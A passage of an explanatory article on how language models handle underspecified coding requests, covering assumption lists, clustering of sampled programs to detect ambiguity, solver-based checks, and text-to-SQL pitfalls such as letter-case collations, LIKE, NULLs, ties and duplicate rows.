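Task 93 is to write a program that encodes text by swapping upper and lower case and replacing each vowel with the letter two places later in the alphabet. "TEST" should become "tgst", but a program that does not swap the case of vowels returns "tGst". Jahan and Wang describe this error as a wrong assumption that the model never raised. Their summary mentions swapping the "case of letters", but the prompt in the Hugging Face copy has "all letters", which includes the vowels, so the model could hardly have listed this as missing information.

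Task 154 is the closest of the four to the name search. The program must check whether a second word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside the first (the rotations of "abc" are "bca" and "cab"). The summary does not mention letter case, and the model listed a case-sensitive check as an assumption. Jahan and Wang judged all three listed assumptions correct but found that the code made no sense. At least on this task, then, the model could identify letter case as a point to settle and still write a program that failed for another reason.

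### Problems with the percentages

The figure of 53% depends on how Jahan and Wang classified a few programs. They describe task 32 as evaluating a polynomial, a formula such as 3 + 2x + x². The prompt already includes a function for that, and the actual task is to find a value of x that makes the formula zero. They attribute the failure to a program that accepts only an even number of coefficients (the numbers that define the formula). But each of the 100 randomly generated tests uses two, four, six or eight coefficients, so this restriction alone could not have caused a failure. Without task 32, only 8 of the 17 failures (47%) relate to listed assumptions, so the claim that more than half do no longer holds.

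Other classifications are open to dispute. The listed "assumption" about negative numbers in task 108 repeats a rule in the prompt, so the program's failure could also count as an ordinary coding error. Task 154 is counted among the other errors, although its nonsensical code may well have broken the correct assumption about rotations. Jahan and Wang sorted the failures by hand and do not report how often two people agreed on a classification.

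The sample is also small. If the 17 failures were a random sample from a larger set, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 77% for the first figure and from 44% to 90% for the second. Repeating the study with a current model would leave even fewer failures to examine, since a model that solves 95% of HumanEval, the same benchmark, fails only about eight problems.

A more basic difficulty is that the list and the code came from separate prompts. The method section does not indicate that the model had its list available when it wrote the program, so the list may not describe that program. Task 55, to compute a number in the Fibonacci sequence, may be an example. The model listed 0 and 1 as the values at positions 0 and 1, but its code gave an error at position 0 and returned 1 at positions 1 and 2. Jahan and Wang classify this as a correct assumption with a faulty implementation,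 but the model may have made a different assumption about where the sequence starts when writing the code.

Wu avoids this problem by counting something as an implicit assumption only if the code behaves as if it were true. Under that definition, the list for task 55 does not describe the program's assumptions at all. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by including the list in the prompt for the code and checking whether the program then follows it more often.

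Jahan and Wang also did not examine the assumptions behind the 147 programs that passed, of which there could be up to 441, so we don't know how well a wrong assumption on the list predicts a failure. If one in ten of the lists for passing programs also contained a wrong assumption, that would be about 15 lists, compared with four for the failed programs, and roughly four out of five warnings would be false alarms. The one in ten is invented, but the real proportion would determine whether checking such lists is worth a user's time.

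A program can pass the reference tests and still not suit a particular user. HumanEval's task 7 asks for a function that keeps only the texts containing a given substring, which is essentially the name search. Its reference solution uses Python's case-sensitive `in`, but in the first three tests no text contains the search term in different capitals, so a program that ignores case would return the same results. Task 7 is not among the 17 failures. Whichever case rule the model chose, the study did not check whether the model's list mentioned it.

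## Many samples that agree on the wrong reading

A model's list of assumptions may not match the program it writes, so another way to look for unstated details is to compare several programs it writes for the same request. If some programs for "find the contacts that match anna" return Anna Berg and others leave her out, the request probably leaves a detail unstated. Several tools use this method, but it fails when the model makes the same wrong choice every time.

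### Grouping programs by their outputs

The comparison usually takes the form of *semantic clustering*, which groups programs by what they do, however different the code looks. It has four steps:

1. Send the same request to the model *k* times and keep all *k* programs.
2. Prepare a set of test inputs, often by asking a model for them.
3. Run every program on every input.
4. Put two programs in the same group, or cluster, if they return the same output for every input.

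*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses the clusters to decide when to ask the user a question. If there is one cluster, the tool treats the request as clear and returns a program. If there are several, it prompts a model to compare the conflicting programs, find the part of the request that explains the difference, and write a question about it. For a request to "sort a list of elements", the question might be whether the order is ascending or descending. In a trial with ten participants, the tool raised GPT-4's pass@1 on a cleaned-up version of MBPP from 71.0% to 80.8%.

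Mu and colleagues assume that a clear request usually leads to programs that behave alike, and an unclear one to programs that behave differently. If the programs differ even though the request is clear, the user has to answer a needless question. If they behave alike even though the request is unclear, the user is not asked anything, and the silent default stays in the code.

Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, express the same test as a formula. If a share p₁ of the samples falls into the first cluster, p₂ into the second and so on, the *semantic entropy* is

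SE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

If twenty programs all fall in one cluster, the entropy is 0. A split of 18 and 2 gives 0.33 with natural logarithms, and an even split between two clusters gives 0.69. ClarifyGPT treats any value above zero as a sign of ambiguity.

SpecFix, a tool built by Jia and colleagues, rewrites the request instead of asking about it. One of their examples is HumanEval's task 93, which asks for a program that swaps upper and lower case and replaces the vowels. In 90% of samples, DeepSeek-V3 swapped the case of only the consonants, and in the other 10% it swapped the case of every letter. Clustering detects this split, but ClarifyGPT didn't resolve it when the researchers had it answer its own questions from the example in the prompt. It asked five questions, four of them irrelevant, and the pass rate fell to zero. SpecFix inserted the word "Additionally" to separate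 the two operations, and every new sample was correct.

SpecFix changed about 24% of the task descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP and raised overall pass@1 by 4.3 percentage points. These tasks often come with worked examples that show what the user wants, and SpecFix relies on them.

Clustering also depends on the test inputs. ClarifyGPT prompts a model for difficult inputs and then alters them automatically. It changes a number by 1, or removes or repeats items in a list or parts of a text. None of these changes turns a lowercase letter into a capital. If the model's own test names are all lowercase, the altered names will be too, and a case-sensitive and a case-insensitive name search will end up in the same cluster.

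### One cluster, and the wrong one

Another example from Jia and colleagues shows how clustering can miss an ambiguity even with good inputs. The task is to remove "repeating" connections from a network. If the connections are A–B, A–B and B–C, a program could delete every connection that occurs more than once, leaving only B–C, or it could keep one copy of each, leaving A–B and B–C.

The researchers sampled 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3, and all of them kept one copy, although the worked example in the prompt required the other reading. Since there is only one cluster, ClarifyGPT's test would not trigger a clarifying question. SpecFix caught the error because it also runs each program on the examples in the prompt, and all 20 programs failed. Without such an example, SpecFix would not have detected the error either.

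*Semantic collapse* occurs when all sampled programs fall into one cluster even though the request fits several readings. It is benign if that cluster matches the intended program and detrimental otherwise. A user cannot tell which case applies without knowing the intended program.

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Cedric Richter and Mike Papadakis of the University of Luxembourg measured how often this happens. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini (a cheaper OpenAI model) and Qwen3-32B (an open model from Alibaba). The tasks were 378 problems from MBPP, the 164 from HumanEval, and 182 LiveCodeBench problems published after 1 January 2025. Each model received the original descriptions and deliberately unclear versions from two earlier studies that Papadakis co-wrote.

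For each task, Richter and Papadakis drew up to ten programs, one at a time, and ran them on the inputs from the benchmark's reference tests. They stopped as soon as a program's outputs differed from the first program's, because a single mismatch rules out collapse. If all ten programs matched, they counted the task as collapsed and then used the reference tests to decide whether the collapse was detrimental.

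MBPP's task 294 is an example of a detrimental collapse. The task is to find the maximum value in a list of mixed types. If the list contains 3, 7.5, 4 and the word "python", the answer could be 7.5 (the largest number) or 4 (the largest integer). Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote code to find the largest number, but the reference tests require the largest integer.

With ten samples, between 50.3% and 73.0% of the unclear MBPP tasks produced a single cluster, depending on the model and the type of flaw in the description. The range was 76.2% to 89.6% on HumanEval and 44.5% to 53.3% on LiveCodeBench. The unclear descriptions made the programs more varied on average, as ClarifyGPT's designers would expect, but the increase came from some of the tasks, and many others showed no variation.

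Richter and Papadakis report that detrimental collapse affected 10% to 16% of tasks with the original MBPP descriptions and 23% to 55% with the unclear ones. Elsewhere they give 10% to 11% for the originals, but this conflicts with their other results. The smallest increase they report is by a factor of 1.45, and every rate after the increase is at least 23%, so at least one model must have started near 16%.

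Agreement still provides some information. The table below uses the paper's results for GPT-4.1-mini on the unclear descriptions. The third column is calculated from the rates of collapse and detrimental collapse.

| Tasks | All ten programs match | Matching programs are correct | A single program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 54% | 36.4% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 42% | 32.7% |
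| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 13% | 11.2% |
| HumanEval | 76.2% | 86% | 71.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.3% | 40% | 25.2% |

On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, when ten programs match, they are correct 54% of the time, compared with 36% for a single program. A match makes a program more likely to be correct, but a tool that treats a match as proof that the request was clear will accept a wrong program in almost half of these cases.

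Qwen3's results should be read with some caution because its pass rates on the incomplete MBPP tasks are identical to GPT-4.1-mini's at all four sample sizes (32.7%, 38.9%, 41.4% and 44.7%). Two different models are unlikely to match so exactly, so this may be a copying error.

### What counts as a wrong reading

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) created the unclear MBPP descriptions for *When Prompts Go Wrong*. They had GPT-4 write three versions of each task description: an ambiguous one with vague wording, an incomplete one with a requirement missing, and a contradictory one with conflicting requirements. Five researchers reviewed the results, judging 85% realistic and finding the intended flaw in 93%. They then edited the rejected descriptions by hand until each passed a second review.

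Some of these changes create the kind of gap that leads to a silent default. HumanEval's task 16 is to count the distinct characters in a text "regardless of case", so the answer for "xyzXYZ" is 3. Larbi and colleagues' incomplete version leaves out this phrase and the examples, so a program that returns 6 fits the request as well as one that returns 3.

Other changes create a different task. MBPP's task 6 asks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit (binary digit). The incomplete version only asks for a function to "check if two numbers differ". Almost any programmer would test whether the numbers are unequal. Ten programs that do so correctly implement the request as written, but they still fail the reference tests, which were written for the original task.

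Even with an original description, the tests don't always match what a user wants. In task 294, many people would say that the maximum of 3, 7.5 and 4 is 7.5. Claude's choice counts as wrong because the task's author had integers in mind, but another user with the same request might be satisfied.

Contradictory descriptions force the model to break a requirement rather than fill a gap. One asks for the *n* smallest items in a dataset, "but return one item only", and no program can do both when *n* is greater than one. In experiments by Larbi and colleagues, GPT-4's pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 73.8% to 45.1% with incomplete descriptions, 34.8% with ambiguous ones, and 6.7% with contradictory ones.

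The collapse results for the contradictory tasks are therefore better read separately. For GPT-4.1-mini, detrimental collapse rose from 11.1% on the original MBPP descriptions to 23.0% on the ambiguous ones and 32.3% on the incomplete ones, a two- to threefold increase. The rate on the contradictory descriptions was 49.7%, about 4.5 times the original.

On LiveCodeBench, making the descriptions unclear hardly changed the rate of detrimental collapse. The rate was 18% to 32% with the original descriptions, and 0.92 to 1.00 times as high with the unclear ones. If misreadings caused most of these failures, removing information should have produced more of them. A simpler explanation is that the models could not solve the problems. GPT-4.1-mini solves only 28% of the original problems with a single sample, and ten programs can share a faulty method even when the model has interpreted the problem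 correctly. The 32% figure in the paper's abstract is therefore weak evidence about wrong readings.

The same objection applies to part of the 10% to 16% on the original MBPP tasks. But Richter and Papadakis manually identified 12 of those tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, so some of the failures probably do come from the wording.

The benchmarks are also difficult to compare because their unclear versions were made in different ways. Larbi and colleagues rewrote the MBPP descriptions as a whole. The HumanEval and LiveCodeBench versions come from *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, which removed one requirement and left the rest of the prompt in place. The lower rate of detrimental collapse on HumanEval may partly reflect these milder changes.

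An alternative to comparing programs is to ask a model directly whether a description is clear. Larbi and colleagues tried this with seven models on 300 original and 300 altered descriptions. On a correlation coefficient where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, the models scored between −0.1 and 0.47. When they had to explain what was unclear, their explanations were nearly always vague or irrelevant. The models were GPT-4 and open models from the same period, so newer ones may do better. Whether models raise such points unprompted is a separate question.

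### What ten matching programs can rule out

Part of the problem is that ten samples are too few. If the model writes a program with some other behaviour with probability *ε*, then *k* independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − *ε*)^*k*. Setting that probability to 5%, for 95% confidence, gives *ε* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), the largest probability that other behaviours could still have after *k* matching samples. Yang and colleagues use the same calculation for the number of outputs somebody has to inspect before discovering an unstated requirement. The table below lists this limit alongside Richter and Papadakis's estimate of the cost of running all 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

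| Matching samples | Other behaviours could still have a probability of up to | Cost for 378 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $6.52 |
| 10 | 26% | $13.04 |
| 25 | 11% | $32.60 |
| 300 | 1% | over $391 |

For example, if a model writes a case-insensitive name search one time in five, all ten samples will be case-sensitive in 11% of runs. In those runs, the user would see complete agreement even though the model writes the case-insensitive version fairly often.

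Richter and Papadakis consider 300 samples too expensive for large-scale use. The samples for one function cost about a dollar, which may be acceptable if a mistake would be serious. In everyday programming, few people are likely to use a tool that multiplies the cost of every request by 300.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose less likely tokens more often, can increase variety without extra compute. For GPT-4.1-mini, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered detrimental collapse on the original MBPP tasks from 15.1% to 10.3%. Going from 10 to 25 samples lowered detrimental collapse from 11.1% to 8.5%.

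The bound describes only what the model tends to write, however many samples a tool draws. If the model writes the intended program once in 200 attempts, there is still a 22% chance that 300 samples will all miss it. If it never writes that program, more samples will not help. The calculation also assumes that the programs produce different outputs on at least one test input.

It also assumes independent samples, but one of the paper's results casts doubt on that. Qwen3's samples formed a single cluster on 92.7% of the unclear HumanEval tasks after five samples, 89.6% after ten, and only 42.7% after 25. About 3% of the tasks split between the fifth and tenth samples, and 47% over the next fifteen. If the samples were independent, splitting should slow down as samples are added, because the tasks that split most easily do so early. Chance is unlikely to produce such a jump over 164 tasks,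 so the runs probably differed in something besides the number of samples.

### Clarification with a simulated user

To find out how collapse affects a tool like ClarifyGPT, Richter and Papadakis simulated conversations with GPT-4.1-mini. The model wrote up to ten programs for each unclear request. If the programs formed more than one cluster, it asked a clarifying question. A second model, which had access to the intended program, answered as the user. This repeated until all the programs matched.

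The questions helped on most of the benchmarks. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the pass rate rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four. On the incomplete tasks, it rose from 32.7% to 51.3%. Both are well below the 75.8% the model achieved with the original descriptions. On HumanEval, the conversations raised the pass rate from 71.4% to 82.9%, close to the 84.1% achieved with the originals. The pass rate rose only slightly on the contradictory tasks (11.2% to 13.8%) and on LiveCodeBench (25.2% to 26.4%).

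On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, 23.0% of requests led to a wrong program and no clarifying questions. Across the five sets of tasks, this share ranged from 11.0% on HumanEval to 49.7% on the contradictory MBPP tasks.

Richter and Papadakis also report that detrimental collapse increased as the conversations went on. On the ambiguous tasks it rose from 23.0% to 37.3% after one question and 48.7% at the end. The pass rate also rose over the same period, so the increase doesn't mean the questions made the programs worse. A conversation ends only when all the programs match, so by then every failure counts as detrimental collapse, and the final figure is 100% minus the pass rate for all five sets of tasks. The questions led to programs that matched, whether or not they were right.

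Of the 48.7% of ambiguous tasks that failed in the end, 23.0 percentage points were tasks on which the model asked no question, and 25.7 were tasks on which it asked but still returned a wrong program. Collapse before the first question therefore explains slightly less than half of the failures.

Richter and Papadakis suggest that questions can fail because each one is about a difference between the sampled programs. If two programs share a basic misreading and differ only in how they handle an empty list, the model asks about the empty list. Once the user answers, the programs match, but the misreading remains.

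Real conversations could go better than these, because a person might notice that an odd question implies a misunderstanding and correct it without being asked. They could also go worse, because the simulated user always had the intended program to consult, while a real user may never have decided what should happen with an empty list.

### Checks that do not rely on repeated samples

If samples from one prompt share the same mistake, it may help to change the task between samples. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a programming contest. The program must replace each question mark in a text with a letter so that the letters of a second text appear in it in order. For "a?a" and "ab", it should return "aba". GPT-4o wrote a correct program with probability 0.07, while its most common wrong program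 had probability 0.23. A tool that picks the largest cluster of agreeing samples would choose the wrong program.

Their tool also has the model solve a related problem, such as an inverse that starts from the result. If the first text is "??" and the completed text is "ab", the inverse program must find every second text that fits, namely "a", "b" and "ab". The tool checks whether solutions to the two problems are consistent. An inverse usually needs a different method, so the same mistake is less likely to appear in both. On two sets of contest problems, this raised the probability of choosing a correct program by 16% over methods such as generated tests, and could identify correct programs as rare as the one in the example.

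*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to formal specifications, which state in logic what a program must do. It discusses HumanEval's task 135, one of the 17 that failed in Jahan and Wang's study. The task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Flash, eight shared an error that allowed −1 even when such a position existed. Only five were correct, so a vote would again pick a wrong specification.

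The researchers instead build two small formal languages for each task from pieces of the sampled specifications. They choose the pieces so that equivalent specifications have different structures in the two languages, which prevents the model from repeating the same formula in new words. The model writes the specification separately in each language. The tool accepts the result only if a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, proves that the two versions mean the same thing. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on HumanEval and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench.

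Both methods mainly catch errors in working out a solution, and they may be less effective when every sample misreads the request in the same way. A model that takes "maximum value" to mean the largest number can write that rule in two languages, or solve its inverse, without any contradiction. A case study in the 2026 paper shows that disagreement between the two language versions can reveal an ambiguity, but agreement does not establish that the model's reading is what the user meant.

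Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use a solver to find differences that test inputs can miss. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times. For every pair of translations, the solver searched for a situation that one allows and the other forbids. This search does not depend on somebody having thought of the right test input, so it is good at finding differences at the edge of a range.

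The check flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. Two of them set limits for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations disagreed about a rate of exactly 200. Some translations of a permitted temperature range included the end points of 33°C and 40°C, and others did not. The model then rewrote the 12 requirements until all five translations matched. The new wording is precise, but a person still has to decide whether each boundary is correct, and Hall and Eiers pass the wording to the user for review.

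If all five translations match from the start, the tool treats the requirement as having a single reading. Like ClarifyGPT, it therefore misses an ambiguity when every sample happens to choose the same reading. By the bound above, other readings could still have a combined probability of up to 45% after five matching samples. Hall and Eiers also report that 44.0% of pairs agree, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If 52 of the 64 requirements had five matching translations, at least 81% of all pairs should agree.

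The user can also make an omission less harmful by giving the same information more than once. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* tested ten models on prompts with one requirement removed. Removing it lowered pass@1 by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. HumanEval descriptions average only 231 characters. LiveCodeBench prompts have a longer explanation, a list of limits, a description of the input format and several worked examples, and these parts often repeat the same information.

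In one LiveCodeBench problem, the program must find the smallest possible sum of a list of *n* distinct positive integers in which no two distinct elements add up to *k*. The researchers removed the words "distinct positive" from the description of the list. The prompt still includes an example with *n* = 2 and *k* = 6, where the answer is 3 (1 + 2). If repeated numbers were allowed, 1 + 1 would give a smaller sum, so the example still implies that the integers must be distinct.

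This redundancy, like the difficulty of the problems, could explain the steady rate of detrimental collapse on LiveCodeBench. The average loss of 0.9 points understates how much the programs changed. For the average model, about 3.7% of the LiveCodeBench problems went from passing to failing when a requirement was missing, and 2.8% went from failing to passing. The experiment removed only one requirement at a time, so redundancy may offer less protection when a prompt has several gaps.

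## Database queries that miss rows

Python compares text exactly unless the programmer adds a step, but whether a database ignores letter case depends on the product and its settings. The user may also see less of the data. A contact search shows whom it found, while a query that adds up sales can return only the total, without showing which rows it included.

### From a question to a query

Relational databases store data in tables, and programs retrieve it with SQL (Structured Query Language). Researchers call the task of turning a plain-language question into a query *text-to-SQL*. Suppose a manager wants the total sales in the East region. The software sends the model the question and the database's schema, which lists the tables, their columns and the type of data in each column. The model might reply with this query:

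```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE region = 'East';
```

The database checks the condition after `WHERE` for each row and adds up the amounts in the rows that satisfy it.

To write the condition, the model has to know how the table spells "East", but a schema usually specifies only that the column contains text. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) describes a similar problem with a column that records whether a person is active. The column contains T for true, F for false or S for suspended, but the schema may show only that it holds a single character. To find inactive people, a model could look for F, for N, or for anything other than T. Even a human expert could not choose without seeing the data, and someone who knows the codes still has to decide whether suspended people count as inactive.

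### One query, several totals

Suppose the sales table has four rows, entered by people with different habits.

| region | amount |
|---|---|
| East | 100 |
| east | 200 |
| EAST | 400 |
| Northeast | 800 |

The manager wants the first three rows, which add up to 700. Whether the query finds them depends on the operator and the *collation*, the set of rules a database uses to compare and sort text. The `=` operator tests whether two texts are equal. `LIKE` compares a text with a pattern, in which `%` stands for any run of characters and `_` for any single character.

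- SQLite, a small database that comes with Python, is case-sensitive for `=`, but its `LIKE` ignores the case of unaccented Latin letters.
- PostgreSQL is case-sensitive for both, and has a separate operator, `ILIKE`, that ignores case.
- MySQL ignores case for both. Since version 8.0, its default collation also ignores accents.
- SQL Server takes its default from the language settings of the computer. With US English settings, it ignores case for both operators.

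Under these rules, the same condition gives different totals.

| Database | `= 'East'` | `LIKE 'East'` | `LIKE '%East%'` |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 100 | 700 | 1,500 |
| PostgreSQL | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MySQL | 700 | 700 | 1,500 |
| SQL Server (US English) | 700 | 700 | 1,500 |

An administrator can change the collation for a whole database or a single column, so knowing which database product is in use isn't enough to tell whether a comparison ignores case. A query that returns the right total in MySQL can return only one-seventh of it after a move to PostgreSQL, even if the query and data stay the same.

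Nothing about the total of 100 shows that rows are missing. If every row had "east" in lower case, SQLite would find no matching rows, and `SUM` would return NULL, the marker for a missing value. A manager who knows that the region had sales would then see that something was wrong. To notice a partial total, the manager would need to know roughly what to expect. `COUNT` can mislead even when no rows match, because it returns 0, which can pass for a real answer.

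Automatic repair can also miss this kind of error. *SDE-SQL* (Xie, Dai and Jiang, 2025) lets a model run short exploratory queries before it writes the final one. Such a query could list the distinct values in the region column and reveal all three spellings. Once the final query has run, however, the tool attempts a repair only if the database reports an error or returns no rows, so it would leave the total of 100 uncorrected. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the full method raised accuracy on a text-to-SQL benchmark by a relative 8%, to 67.67%, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the gain came from finding the right spellings.

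### Letter case in WikiSQL and BIRD

WikiSQL, an early benchmark of 80,654 questions about Wikipedia tables, provides some evidence of how often questions and tables differ in capitalization. For *LLMSQL*, Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues (2025) cleaned the dataset and ran each question's reference query in SQLite. They report that 49.25% of the queries returned nothing and that, for 41.22%, changing only the capitalization produced a result.

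The 41.22% must be a share of all queries, which means letter case accounts for about 84% of the empty results. The paper introduces the figure with the words "of these", which would make it a share of the empty results and only about 20% of all queries. But the paper also gives the unexplained remainder as 8.03%, and 41.22% and 8.03% add up to 49.25%, the share of all queries that returned nothing.

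These were the benchmark's reference queries, not model-written ones, so the result shows how common the risk is but not how often models make the mistake. It also depends on SQLite's case-sensitive `=`, so a database that ignores case would have returned far fewer empty results.

However, the count of empty results leaves out some missed rows. One question is how many people attended "when the opponent was twins". The reference query looks for "twins" but the table has "Twins", so its `COUNT` returns 0, which Pihulski and colleagues did not treat as empty. (The query also counts games when it should add up attendance, and the correct answer is 23,849.) The count of empty results also leaves out queries that found only some of the matching rows.

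To repair the dataset, the researchers tried different capitalizations until a query returned something, then used the successful spelling in both the query and the question. The questions in the new benchmark, LLMSQL, therefore match the tables, which makes it a poor test of how models handle letter case. The prompt also limits models to `=`, `!=`, `<` and `>` and five functions such as `SUM`, so they could not use `LIKE` or convert the text to lower case to avoid a mismatch. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, answered 88.4% of a sample of 1,000 questions correctly under these conditions.

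A similar mismatch appears in BIRD, a harder benchmark built on larger and messier databases. In *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues (2024) checked all 106 development questions about a bank's database. One question capitalizes "East" and "North", but the table stores them in lower case. The researchers expected a model to copy the question's capitalization unless it knew how the database stored the values. They corrected the question by putting the words in lower case, which few users would think to do.

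Wretblad and colleagues found problems with capitals in seven of the 106 questions about one database, but in none of 80 questions about four others. The risk seems to vary greatly between databases, and a single column with unusual capitals can affect several questions. They describe SQL as case-sensitive when it compares text. This is true of `=` in SQLite, which BIRD uses, but the original question would have worked in MySQL with its default settings.

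Later audits of BIRD have focused on wrong reference queries. Wretblad and colleagues judged 22 of the 106 reference queries for the bank database to be wrong. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 6.91% of the reference queries in BIRD's development set. In *ROSE*'s own sample, about 25% of the items were flagged by at least one annotator. These rates are hard to compare because the first covers one database and the last counts an item even if only one annotator objected. None of them separates letter-case errors from other errors.

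### Replacing = with LIKE

A common fix for missed rows is to replace `=` with `LIKE`. As the totals above show, this works in SQLite, changes nothing in PostgreSQL and is unnecessary in MySQL.

The fix can also match unwanted rows. Programmers often put percent signs around the search term to allow for extra words, and `LIKE '%East%'` then includes Northeast in three of the four databases. The total becomes 1,500, more than twice the correct figure. A search for "anna" that returns Susanna Holm makes the same mistake, but the extra row is harder to notice here because the query returns only a total.

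Even without percent signs, `LIKE` can match too many rows if the search term contains an underscore. A search for the account `team_1` also finds `team-1` and `teamA1`, because the underscore stands for any single character. Usernames, file names and product codes often contain underscores, so a model that replaces every `=` with `LIKE` could produce queries that treat separate accounts as one.

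A safer fix for this table is `LOWER(region) = 'east'`, which returns 700 in all four databases. It excludes Northeast and treats underscores as ordinary characters. In SQLite, however, `LOWER` and `LIKE` handle case only for unaccented letters by default, so "Öst", Swedish for east, would still not match "öst". None of these conditions matches "E." or "Eastern", so listing the distinct values in the column remains the better check.

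### Ties, duplicates and missing values

Letter case affects which rows satisfy a condition. A query can also go wrong in how it sorts, counts or skips rows. Take a table of four people:

| name | age |
|---|---|
| Ana | 71 |
| Ben | 71 |
| Carla | 40 |
| David | NULL |

Renggli and colleagues use the question "What is the first name of the oldest person?" to show how two reasonable queries can differ. Adapted to this table, the queries are:

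```sql
SELECT name FROM people
WHERE age = (SELECT MAX(age) FROM people);

SELECT name FROM people
ORDER BY age DESC LIMIT 1;
```

The first query finds the highest age and returns everyone who has it, in this case Ana and Ben. The second sorts the table from highest age to lowest and keeps one row. In SQLite and MySQL, that row is either Ana or Ben, because the query doesn't specify how to break the tie. The user sees one name, with nothing to show that two people tied.

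In PostgreSQL, the second query returns David, whose age is missing, because PostgreSQL sorts missing values as if they were the largest. SQLite and MySQL sort them as if they were the smallest, so the same mistake appears there in a search for the youngest person.

Renggli and colleagues list three ways a system could handle a tie for the oldest person: return everyone who tied, pick one of them at random, or first check whether there is a single oldest person. They recommend that the instructions specify which one to use, since the question assumes that only one person is the oldest.

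Ordinary conditions also drop rows where the value being compared is missing. In SQL, a comparison with NULL is neither true nor false, and `WHERE` keeps only rows for which the condition is true. A search for people whose age is not 71 therefore returns Carla, whose age is recorded, but not David, whose age is missing. In a sales table, the total for East and the total for everything except East may not add up to total sales, because neither includes the rows with no region. Python analysis code handles missing values differently.

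The question "What ages do people have?" can be answered with or without duplicates and missing values. A plain list gives 71, 71, 40 and NULL. Adding `DISTINCT` removes the second 71, and adding `IS NOT NULL` removes the missing value. The query could also count the people of each age. Renggli and colleagues combine these options into six different queries for the same question.

Duplicates can distort results more when a query joins tables. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He et al., 2025) discusses a question about how many male patients with a certain disease underwent testing and did not stay in hospital. The query joins a table of patients to a table of examinations, which produces one row per examination. A patient with two examinations therefore adds 2 to `COUNT(id)` but only 1 to `COUNT(DISTINCT id)`. The paper considers both readings reasonable, since the larger number could describe the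 hospital's workload, but someone counting patients needs the smaller one.

### A small database on which two queries differ

Text-to-SQL benchmarks usually measure *execution accuracy*. They run the generated query and the reference query on the benchmark's own database and count the generated query as correct if the results match. Both queries about the hospital return 2 on BIRD's database, so they get the same score.

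SpotIt, the tool that Klopfenstein and colleagues built, tries to construct a database on which the two queries give different results:

1. It starts with at most one row per table and leaves the values in the row unknown.
2. It translates both queries into logical formulas about those values and adds the requirement that the results differ.
3. A solver looks for values that satisfy all the formulas.
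4. If there are none, the tool allows one more row per table and tries again, up to a limit of five.
5. If the solver finds values, the tool builds the database and runs both queries on it to confirm the difference.

Suppose one query selects numbers greater than 1 and another selects numbers greater than 2. A single row containing 2 distinguishes them, because only the first query returns it. In SQLite, a row containing "east" would likewise distinguish `= 'East'` from `LIKE 'East'`. The solver works out such values from the queries, much as Hall and Eiers's tool does for safety requirements.

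SpotIt was used to check queries from ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD's 1,533 development questions. The systems' execution accuracy ranged from 63.4% to 71.3%. Scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points when a query was also marked wrong if SpotIt found a database on which it and the reference query returned different results. Reusing the databases found for one system to test the others increased the drops to between 10.2 and 14.3 points. The top system fell to fourth place. On average, SpotIt took less than four seconds to find such a database.

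Most of the differences appeared with three or fewer rows per table. The number of differences rose sharply between one row and two, perhaps because a table with one row cannot contain a tie or a duplicate. For example, one of SpotIt's databases has two comments with equal scores, and two queries for the comment with the highest score, both ending in `LIMIT 1`, return different comments.

System errors explain only part of the drop in scores. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 differences between the top system's queries and the reference queries, and attributed 26% to the system and 10% to ambiguous questions, which leaves 64% for faulty reference queries. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but differed from the reference query on one of SpotIt's databases. The reference query was wrong in 31 of those cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems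 were wrong in two.

The sample allows a rough estimate of how often execution accuracy hides a choice between readings. Five of the 50 sampled cases, or 10%, involved an ambiguous question. With reused databases, SpotIt found that 207 of the top system's queries differed from the reference. If 10% of those involved an ambiguous question, that would be about 21 of the 1,533 questions, or 1.4%. This is a minimum because it leaves out ambiguous questions on which the system had already failed the official test. Because the 10% comes from only five cases, the true share could easily be half or twice as large.

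### Judging a query by what the user meant

SpotIt still compares each query with the reference, whereas ROSE, a measure proposed by Pei and colleagues, judges whether the query answers the question. If the query runs but its result differs from the reference result, a language model first assesses the query without seeing the reference query. If this model accepts the query, a second model compares it with the reference to find a reason to reject it. The second model can also label the reference as wrong or the question as ambiguous. When the two results match, only the second model checks the query, in case the match is a coincidence.

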